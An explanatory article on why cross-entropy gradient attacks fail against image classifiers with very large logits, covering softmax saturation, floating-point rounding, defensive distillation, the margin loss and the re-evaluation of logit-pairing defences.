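# Why cross-entropy attacks fail on models with large logits, and whether logit noise and scale-invariant losses remove the apparent robustness

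## Logits, cross-entropy and how gradient attacks test a classifier

An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to compute a score for each possible class, such as "cat" or "truck", and outputs the class with the highest score. Neural networks do this very well on ordinary pictures, but *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that a deliberately chosen change, too small for a person to notice, can change a network's output. The paper named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Researchers have since proposed hundreds of classifiers meant to resist such changes, and they evaluate each one by attacking it and counting how often it still classifies pictures correctly.

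Most attacks used to test a classifier's robustness follow the gradient of a loss function called cross-entropy. When the classifier's scores are very large, this gradient can shrink until the computer rounds it to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow and fails, so the classifier looks robust even if it isn't. Since 2016 researchers have repaired the attack in several ways, including adding noise to the scores and using losses that don't depend on the scores' scale. Others have built versions of these two ideas into classifiers as defences.

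### The standard test

The most common version of the test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image is a list of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. Papers write this limit as ε = 8/255 because they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. Any altered image within the limit that the classifier gets wrong counts as an adversarial example. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the attack.

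A network with ordinary training has essentially no robust accuracy. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports an attack on one with 97.5% clean accuracy, which classified none of the attacked pictures correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the 98 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for this setting. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. Even a perfect classifier would probably not reach 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated that people also level off near 90%, because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels.

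Robust accuracy is also an average, so a model with 90% robust accuracy may have some inputs that are very easy to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) proposes a separate audit to find them.

### From logits to a loss

The raw class scores are the logits. For a classifier with $K$ classes, write them $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, positive numbers that add up to 1:

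$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class $y$:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the logits (4, 2, 1), and the first class is correct. The exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the cross-entropy loss is −log 0.844 = 0.170. The loss is near zero when the classifier is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the image.

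To do that the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture $x$, meaning the list of numbers that tells, for each colour value, how fast the loss rises if that value goes up. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

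So the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The weights here are −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. All three go to zero as $p_y$ approaches 1, which is the source of the problem with large logits.

### One step of projected gradient descent

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast attack that needs a single gradient: move every colour value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same thing repeatedly in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool, with the update

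$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \eta\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and $\Pi$ (the projection) pulls any value that has strayed beyond the limit back to the edge of it. On CIFAR-10 they used a limit of 8 and steps of 2, taking 7 steps per picture in training and 20 in their hardest test.

A toy picture with two pixel values, 100 and 150, is enough to follow one step. Suppose the logits are (4, 2, 1) as before. Raising the first pixel by 1 adds 0.10 to the correct logit and takes 0.10 from the second logit. Raising the second pixel by 1 takes 0.05 from the correct logit and adds 0.05 to the second, and the third logit never moves. The formula then gives

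- for the first pixel, −0.156 × 0.10 + 0.114 × (−0.10) = −0.027
- for the second pixel, −0.156 × (−0.05) + 0.114 × 0.05 = +0.014

The signs are minus and plus, so a step of size 2 gives the picture (98, 152). Both values are still within 8 of where they started, so the projection changes nothing. The logits are now (3.7, 2.3, 1), and the loss has risen from 0.170 to 0.273. After three steps the logits are (3.1, 2.9, 1) and the classification is still correct. After the fourth they are (2.8, 3.2, 1). The second class now has the largest logit, so the attack has found an adversarial example, at the maximum permitted distance of 8. A fifth step would go to (90, 160), and the projection would return it to (92, 158).

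This step used only the signs of the gradient, so a gradient of one millionth would have moved the picture just as far. A gradient of exactly zero has no sign, so the picture would not have moved.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Ideally, we would know a classifier's true robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that it gets right and for which no adversarial example exists within the limit. Nobody can check this by brute force, since a single CIFAR-10 photograph can have around 10 to the power 3,780 neighbours within the limit. Random sampling is no substitute. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, whereas an adversary deliberately searches for that failure.

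An attack searches for adversarial examples. Finding one shows that the classifier is vulnerable on that image, but finding none may mean either that none exists or that the search was poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack can only lower it. For example, one CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, which fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

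*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes the same mismatch in terms of distance. An attack shows that some change of a given size can fool the model, while a security guarantee has to show that no smaller change can. Such guarantees have been proved for some networks, but Carlini and colleagues judged in 2019 that the best defences without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness. Most of the field therefore still relies on attacks.

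### What an attacker can see

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by the information they use, and three kinds of attacker matter here.

A white-box attack, such as PGD, uses full access to the model, including its weights, to compute gradients. A score-based black-box attacker can only submit images and read the logits or probabilities. The attacker can use these scores to estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change, or can try random changes and keep those that help. A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted class, such as "cat" or "truck".

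The last of these works surprisingly well. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, often plain noise, and takes a random walk towards the original image, rejecting any step that would make the classification correct again. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network it found changes about as small as those found by the best gradient attacks, but it needed many more queries.

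In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains a substitute network, attacks it, and tries the resulting images on the target. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a later benchmark of black-box attacks, uses the same division into score-based, decision-based and transfer-based methods.

Evaluations normally assume a white-box attacker, following the old security principle that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. Robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, as Carlini and colleagues note, but the reverse does not hold.

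### Gradient masking and its signs

Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The gradient may be zero, too noisy, or point the wrong way. Goodfellow gives the simple example of a staircase function that rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels before passing it to an ordinary network. The network's predictions hardly change and it is as easy to fool as before, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere because the staircase is flat between steps.

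A defender can do this on purpose, or the network can learn it in training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied a network that had trained on examples from a one-step attack and had learned to make that attack weak. Its gradients were larger on average than those of an undefended network (0.17 against 0.10), but they were a poor guide to where the loss was high. The white-box one-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of test pictures, while pictures made on a different, undefended network caused errors on 36.3%.

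That reversal is one of five warning signs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set out:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows everything the other knows and more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures. It could simply paint every picture the same grey, and no classifier can tell identical pictures apart.
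- Random sampling (100,000 points or more) finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) independently concluded that much of the reported progress against white-box attacks was illusory.

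The second sign is probably the most telling for large logits. Croce and Hein ran an improved PGD on cross-entropy, and also a score-based random search called Square Attack, against dozens of published models. Two of their CIFAR-10 results show the normal order and the reversed one (the last column counts a picture as lost if any of the four attacks in their AutoAttack set fools the model):

| Model | Clean accuracy | White-box, cross-entropy | Black-box, Square | All four attacks |
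|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues (2019) | 81.30% | 79.67% | 47.99% | 40.22% |

The gradient attack barely lowered the second model's accuracy, but a random search without gradients lowered it by more than thirty points. About half of the 79.67% was apparent robustness.

The signs can also be faint. Gomes tested a defence called Feature Scatter, which kept 67.5% accuracy under PGD and 67.0% under a black-box attack, a gap too small to raise suspicion. PGD without a limit reduced accuracy to 0%, as it should, but AutoAttack reduced it to 39.0% at the usual limit. The only real hint was that accuracy under PGD fell by only six points when the limit was doubled to 16/255, while that of a sounder model in the same comparison fell from 59.0% to 33.0%. Authors still use these checks routinely. *Improving Adversarial Robustness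 via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that accuracy falls with more steps and with a larger limit, and that Square is weaker than the white-box attacks. A robust defence should pass these checks, but passing them does not prove that a defence is robust.

### Multiplying the logits changes no decision

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number $c$ doesn't change which logit is largest, so the classifier gives the same answer for every picture, including those altered within the attacker's limit. A wrong logit $z_i$ exceeds the correct logit $z_y$ exactly when $c z_i$ exceeds $c z_y$. The original and rescaled classifiers therefore have the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy.

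Cross-entropy does change. For the logits (4, 2, 1), with the first class correct:

| Multiplier | Logits | Answer | Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 1, 0.5) | class 1 | 0.629 | 0.464 |
| 1 | (4, 2, 1) | class 1 | 0.844 | 0.170 |
| 10 | (40, 20, 10) | class 1 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

(Adding the same number to every logit, by contrast, changes neither the answer nor the loss.)

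Ordinary training on cross-entropy tends to make the logits larger even if nobody deliberately multiplies them, because scaling them up lowers the loss on any picture that the network already gets right.

The invariance also helps detect bad measurements. Dividing all of a model's logits by 10 does not change its true robust accuracy, so if an attack gives different figures before and after the division, at least one of them is wrong. Both are upper bounds on the true value, so the lower one is closer to it. This problem cannot affect a decision-based attack, which uses only predicted labels that are the same at every scale. It can affect PGD on cross-entropy, as well as a score-based attack that reads probabilities instead of logits, because at a multiplier of 10 those probabilities barely change with the input.

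## Defensive distillation and the discovery of vanishing attack gradients, 2015 to 2017

Researchers discovered the problem with large logits through defensive distillation, a training method that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The method cut the success rate of one attack from 95.89% to 0.45% with almost no loss of accuracy. Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the method had made the logits about a hundred times larger, and that a small correction to the attack made it succeed again.

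### Training at one temperature and running at another

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network labels the training pictures with probabilities, and a small network learns from those labels. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size, because they wanted resistance to attack and not compression. Their method uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit:

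$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. The logits (4, 2, 1) give 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 at $T = 1$, but 0.339, 0.332 and 0.329 at $T = 100$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training pictures at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
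3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

Papernot and colleagues argued for the method by noting that the derivative of a probability with respect to a pixel contains a factor of $1/T$, so for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the picture. They expected the network's weights to keep this low sensitivity after step 4, but wrote that this needed more formal analysis.

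Training, however, pushes the network to produce probabilities that match the labels, and when its logits are divided by 100, it can only produce confident probabilities by making them about 100 times larger. Step 4 then removes the division but keeps the large logits.

### The reported results

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. At each step, it picks the pixels that most raise the model's score for a wrong class chosen in advance. They let it change up to 112 pixels per image and ran it on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. From each dataset, they took 100 images and tried to make the model misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes.

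| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

With defensive distillation, clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then reported that distillation at a temperature of 100 reduced the success rate of FGSM, a one-step attack, on MNIST from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

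The table shows that distillation at temperature 1 did almost nothing, even though the network still learned from soft labels. This suggests that learning from soft labels does not make the network robust.

Two other measurements in the 2015 paper look, in hindsight, like signs of a saturated softmax. The first is the network's confidence. Papernot and colleagues averaged its top probability over the CIFAR-10 test set, counting each misclassified image as zero. At a temperature of 20, this average was 81.06% and the accuracy was 81.39%, so the network's average confidence on the images it classified correctly was about 99.6%.

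At a distillation temperature of 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 test images had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. The computation used single precision, a 32-bit number format that loses accuracy below about $10^{-38}$ and has no positive number smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so most of these gradients were either zero or close to the smallest number the format could represent. Papernot and colleagues took the tiny gradients as evidence of a smoother network, and saw no clear way for an attacker who knew about the defence to adapt to it.

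### The attack of 2016

A simple way around the vanishing gradients is to divide all the logits by 100. This doesn't change any of the network's decisions, so an attacker can compute gradients on the rescaled logits and use them against the original network.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence on MNIST and measured the logits. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. They also explained why the JSMA attack failed. The version that Papernot and colleagues used against distilled networks follows the gradients of the probabilities, which had vanished. The original version follows the gradients of the logits, which don't vanish, but it gives every logit equal importance. A change from −100 to −90 in the logit of a very unlikely class counts as much as a change from 10 to 0 in the logit of the leading class. Larger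 logits make this flaw worse, and the attack often leaves a useful pixel unchanged because of its effect on irrelevant classes.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by the temperature $T$ before computing the probabilities and following their gradient. They also used a simpler rule for choosing pixels. Against the network distilled at a temperature of 100, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of pictures and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an undistilled network it succeeded on 86%. Carlini and Wagner note that this comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but the results show no sign that distillation added security.

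*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that dividing the logits by $T$ did not make FGSM work, but cannot explain why. This failure shows that restoring the gradient isn't always enough to make a weak attack succeed. It probably matters little for the verdict on the defence, because stronger attacks found adversarial examples for every picture.

### Deriving the gradient

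The cross-entropy gradient in the previous section comes from differentiating the loss, $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_i$. The term $-z_y$ adds −1 for the correct class only, so the derivative of the loss is $p_y - 1$ for the correct logit and $p_i$ for each wrong one. The logits depend on the picture $x$, so by the chain rule these derivatives are the weights on the logits' gradients in the earlier formula.

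The probabilities add up to 1, which makes $p_y - 1$ equal to minus the sum of the wrong-class probabilities. Substituting this gives a more revealing form:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

In the cross-entropy gradient, each wrong class contributes the direction that narrows the gap between its logit and the correct class's logit, weighted by that wrong class's predicted probability. When the network is confident in the correct class, these weights are all tiny.

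In exact arithmetic, this would not hurt PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If the logits of the toy picture from the previous section are multiplied by 10, they become (40, 20, 10), and the second class has a probability of about $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$. The gradient shrinks from −0.027 to about $-4.1 \times 10^{-9}$ for the first pixel and from +0.014 to about $+2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ for the second. The signs are the same, so PGD takes the same step. The attack stops only if the gradient entries become exactly zero.

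### What rounding does to it

A single-precision number has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Its resolution is coarse near 1, where adding anything smaller than $2^{-24}$ (about $6 \times 10^{-8}$) returns exactly 1, and far finer near zero, where the smallest positive number is $2^{-149}$ (about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$). The two kinds of weight in the gradient reach these two limits at very different logit gaps.

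Standard software subtracts the largest logit from all the others before taking exponentials, so that none of them overflows. If the correct class leads by a gap $\Delta$ and only one rival matters, then

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

When $\Delta$ exceeds $24 \ln 2$, about 16.6, the term $e^{-\Delta}$ is too small to change the 1 in the denominator, so the computer rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1. The loss and the weight $p_y - 1$ are then exactly 0. The rival's weight is $e^{-\Delta}$, which the computer can still represent.

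Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) call this fault Softmax Collapse in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. In their example, the logits are (9, −9, −9), and two widely used software libraries return a loss of zero and a zero gradient for the correct logit. Barron et al. measure the correct logit's lead against all the wrong classes together, so with ten classes the threshold is a logit gap between 16.6 and 18.8, depending on how many other wrong classes have logits close to the runner-up's.

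The gradient that remains can point the wrong way. Give the toy picture a third pixel, and suppose that raising it by 1 adds 1.0 to the correct logit and 0.5 to the second logit, on the scale where the logits are (40, 20, 10). Raising this pixel widens the gap, so the attacker should lower it. In exact arithmetic the gradient is about

$$-2.1 \times 10^{-9} \times 1.0 + 2.1 \times 10^{-9} \times 0.5 \approx -1.0 \times 10^{-9}$$

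and PGD lowers the pixel. In single precision the first term is gone, the sum is $+1.0 \times 10^{-9}$, and PGD raises it. For the original two pixels the rounding does no harm, because there the two logits move in opposite directions and either term alone has the right sign. An attack in this range is therefore damaged, and by how much depends on how often a pixel moves the correct and wrong logits together.

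At a gap of about 103 the rival's weight reaches the smallest number in the format, and beyond that it underflows. All entries of the gradient are then zero and PGD leaves the picture as it found it. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, give this limit for three number formats:

| Format | Gap at which $p_y$ rounds to 1 | Gap at which the wrong-class weights underflow |
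|---|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits) | 7.6 | 16.64 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 16.6 | 103.28 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 36.7 | 744.44 |

The figure 16.6 appears twice by coincidence, because $2^{-24}$ is both the smallest positive number in half precision and the point at which adding a number to 1 in single precision no longer changes the result. Some processors treat the very smallest numbers as zero to save time, which lowers the single-precision limit to about 88, the figure that Barron and colleagues use.

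Real defences fall on both sides of these limits. Yu and Xu plotted the logit gaps of three published CIFAR-10 models. Two of them stayed below about 10, so underflow can't explain why any attack failed on those. The third model, by Atzmon and colleagues, has gaps in the thousands, and a random search had beaten the gradient attack on it by more than thirty points. A cross-entropy attack would fail on that model even in double precision, and later experiments on number precision support this.

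### The same formula in different software

The loss of the correct-class term at 16.6 is a property of the program and not of cross-entropy itself. It happens because the software computes $p_y$ first and then subtracts 1. The expression

$$-\frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

is algebraically the same and never adds a tiny number to 1 in the numerator, so it stays accurate until underflow. Barron and colleagues build their replacement on it. With their version an attack at a gap of 50 would still step in the right direction, while the same attack with the standard function might not.

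The order of operations matters even more for a targeted attack, in which the attacker tries to reach one chosen wrong class $t$ by lowering the cross-entropy for that class. The two main weights in the gradient are then $p_t - 1$ for the target and $p_y$ for the correct class. On a confident network these are close to −1 and 1, so neither underflows. But a program that rounds $p_t$ to zero before taking its logarithm loses the information needed to compute this gradient. Carlini and Wagner used targeted attacks on distilled networks and attribute the vanishing gradients to the rounded softmax output, so this is presumably what happened there.

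Such failures are easy to miss because, as Goodfellow points out, numerical errors of this kind raise no warning.

### Scale also shifts the attack between classes

Multiplying the logits has another effect on a cross-entropy attack, and this one would remain on a computer with unlimited precision. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, write out the gradient when a number $c$ multiplies all logits. In the notation used here it is

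$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(cz) = c \sum_{i \neq y} p_i^{(c)}\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

where $p_i^{(c)}$ is the probability that the softmax gives to class $i$ after the multiplication. The factor $c$ in front is positive and has no effect on signs. The probabilities inside the sum do have one, because the ratio between the weights of two wrong classes is

$$\frac{p_i^{(c)}}{p_j^{(c)}} = e^{c(z_i - z_j)}$$

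For the logits (4, 2, 1), the second class gets 2.7 times the weight of the third. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises this ratio to about 22,000, so the third class has practically no influence. Dividing them by 10 instead lowers it to 1.1, and the two wrong classes count almost equally.

This can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose raising some pixel brings the second class 0.01 closer to the correct one and pushes the third class 0.02 further away. The gradient for this pixel is positive if the second class has more than twice the weight of the third, and negative otherwise. PGD therefore raises the pixel at the original scale and at ten times that scale, but lowers it when the logits are divided by 10.

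Which behaviour works better depends on which classes the attack can reach within the permitted distance. Concentrating on the runner-up is efficient if that class is reachable, but wastes steps if only another class is. Spreading the weight lets the attack pursue other classes too, but part of each step then goes toward classes it can't reach.

The effect disappears with only two classes, because there is only one wrong class, so the sum has one term and the signs are the same at every scale.

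When rescaling the logits improves an attack, we can't tell why from the improvement alone. In a ten-class problem, dividing a distilled network's logits by 100 makes the gradient large enough to survive rounding, but it also restores some weight to the less likely wrong classes. Rounding is the obvious explanation for distilled networks, because their gradients vanish, but not for a model with a logit gap of 5.

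### The margin loss

Dividing by $T$ works if the attacker knows a suitable $T$. In their longer paper Carlini and Wagner found a more general solution, which was to leave out the softmax. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit:

$$L = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin loss is negative while the classification is correct and positive once a wrong class has the largest logit. Its gradient is the gradient of the largest wrong logit minus that of the correct logit. The weights on these two terms stay at exactly 1 and −1 however confident the network is, because the loss has no exponentials to saturate. For the logits (4, 2, 1) the loss is −2, and for (40, 20, 10) it is −20. Multiplying the logits by 10 also multiplies the gradient by 10, so its signs don't change. On the third pixel of the example above, where rounding made the cross-entropy attack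 move in the wrong direction, the margin loss has a gradient of 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and PGD correctly lowers the pixel.

The value of the margin loss depends on the scale of the logits, so the loss isn't strictly scale-invariant. Dividing the margin by another difference of logits, as the later DLR loss does, removes this dependence.

As the multiplier $c$ grows, cross-entropy puts nearly all of its wrong-class weight on the runner-up, and its gradient direction approaches that of the margin loss. With unlimited numerical precision, an attacker who used cross-entropy on a network with enormous logits would in effect be using the margin loss. The margin loss ignores every wrong class except the runner-up, which Yu and Xu argue makes attacks weaker.

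Carlini and Wagner originally had another reason to choose the margin loss, which was that it needed smaller changes to the image than cross-entropy did. Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, by minimising the size of the change plus a constant times a loss. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that the earliest attack on neural networks had the same form but used cross-entropy as the loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on an ordinary MNIST network. With randomly chosen target classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss both succeeded every time, but cross-entropy needed an average change of 4.35 and the margin loss 3.47. They call cross-entropy the worst performer of the seven, which is true only of the size of the change among the losses that always succeeded. Three losses built directly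 on the probabilities failed on about half the images.

Their explanation is again the flatness of the softmax. The average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original picture and about $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. The constant therefore has to be huge for the search to start moving, but it is far too large once the gradient grows, so the search overshoots. This happened on a network with no defence, so saturation hindered attacks even when the logits had not been multiplied by 100.

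### Every picture broken

With the margin loss Carlini and Wagner built three attacks, one for each common way to measure the size of a change: the number of altered pixels, the ordinary straight-line distance, and the largest change to any single value. All three succeeded on 100% of the pictures they tried, on networks with and without distillation at a temperature of 100. The average changes they needed, for a randomly chosen target class and with values running from 0 to 1, were:

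| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels altered | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Straight-line distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest single change | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where two of the distances rose by about 80%. But the distilled model's distance of 0.023 is still less than 6 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, which is below the limit of 8 that became standard and far from the near-immunity in the original results.

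They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST. With JSMA, they saw the same steep fall in attack success as the temperature rose. With their own L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, so raising the temperature made JSMA fail without moving adversarial examples farther from the original inputs.

A further test avoided using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary network until the wrong class's logit exceeded all the others by a set margin, then tested the resulting images on the distilled network. With a margin of 40, the distilled network misclassified all of them. Between two ordinary networks, a margin of 20 was enough for nearly all the images to transfer. They recommended transfer tests for any new defence, because these work even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

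### Saturation elsewhere in the network

The margin loss removes the softmax from the attacker's calculation, but gradients can also vanish deeper inside the network. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, proposed a defence that drives the network's internal units into saturation. A sigmoid unit, for example, outputs a number between 0 and 1, and near either end its output barely changes when its input does.

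Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a small network of this kind and attacked it with FGSM. Accuracy under attack was 96.6%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the pictures, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM left those pictures unchanged. On the rest, the nonzero entries were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal, yet the attack succeeded on 62% of these pictures. This is good evidence for the claim about signs, because even tiny, unreliable gradients were often enough for the attack to succeed.

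To get a usable gradient, Brendel and Bethge made the sigmoids less steep, which barely changes the network's outputs, and computed the gradient on this softened copy. The resulting images reduced the unsoftened network's accuracy to 1.7%. The two also tested a version with ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged. Its softmax had saturated, as in distillation, and scaling down the last layer for the gradient computation reduced accuracy under attack from 98.0% to 8.4%. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be sure that the same attack would break the networks built by the defence's inventors. They left it to the inventors to show that the defence's robustness had some other source.

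In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped invent the defence, acknowledged that attackers could evade it with images made on another network or with stronger optimisation. They attributed the success of stronger optimisation to gradient masking. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. It estimates the first network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with some units randomly switched off, then trains the second network to place images the first network was uncertain about in an extra "outlier" class. On MNIST, attacks through a substitute network did about as well as direct ones, which they took as a sign that masking was now less likely. They described the evaluation as preliminary, and one of the three attacks still evaded the defence over a range of settings.

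## Defences that penalised logits and the tests that misjudged them, 2018 to 2019

Defensive distillation had made adversarial examples hard to find by making logits very large. In 2018 researchers did the opposite, adding training penalties that keep logits small or similar to one another. Under PGD with its usual settings, some of the resulting networks seemed nearly as robust as networks trained with methods that need much more computation. Longer attacks with many starting points removed almost all of that apparent robustness for two of the three penalties. Saturation can't explain why PGD failed at its usual settings, because the logits were small.

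### Three penalties

The main defence at the time was adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, either alone or mixed with clean ones. It is slow because each training step requires a new PGD attack. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed one addition to adversarial training and two substitutes that need less computation.

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalises the difference between a picture's logits before and after an attack. For a batch of $m$ pictures $x_i$ with attacked versions $\tilde{x}_i$, training minimises

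$$J + \lambda\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(z(x_i),\, z(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

where $J$ is the ordinary training loss, $D$ measures how far apart two lists of logits are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Clean logit pairing (CLP) needs no attack. It applies the same penalty to random pairs of clean pictures, which usually belong to different classes:

$$J + \lambda\, \frac{2}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m/2} D\big(z(x_i),\, z(x_{i+m/2})\big)$$

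Clean logit pairing penalises a classifier for giving different logits to randomly paired pictures, even though a cat and a truck should get different logits. Kannan and colleagues included it only as a control and were surprised that it worked. They guessed that the network was reducing the penalty by shrinking all its logits, so they also tried a third method, logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits directly. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing take little compute, but both also added random noise to the training pictures. On MNIST, this noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from near 0% to about 25%.

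The reported accuracies are under white-box attack, with limits on pixel changes given on the 0 to 255 scale. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Limit | Adversarial training | With ALP | Best cheap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5 | 93.2% | 96.4% | 86.4% (squeezing) |
| SVHN | 12 | 44.4% | 46.9% | 39.1% (CLP) |
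| ImageNet | 16 | 3.9% | 27.9% | not reported |

The ImageNet result drew the most attention, but it came from targeted attacks of at most 10 steps.

### Longer attacks and more starting points

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model released with the ALP code. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. Under attacks of up to 1,000 steps, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly and assigned the attacker's chosen class to 98.6%. ALP's inventors accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

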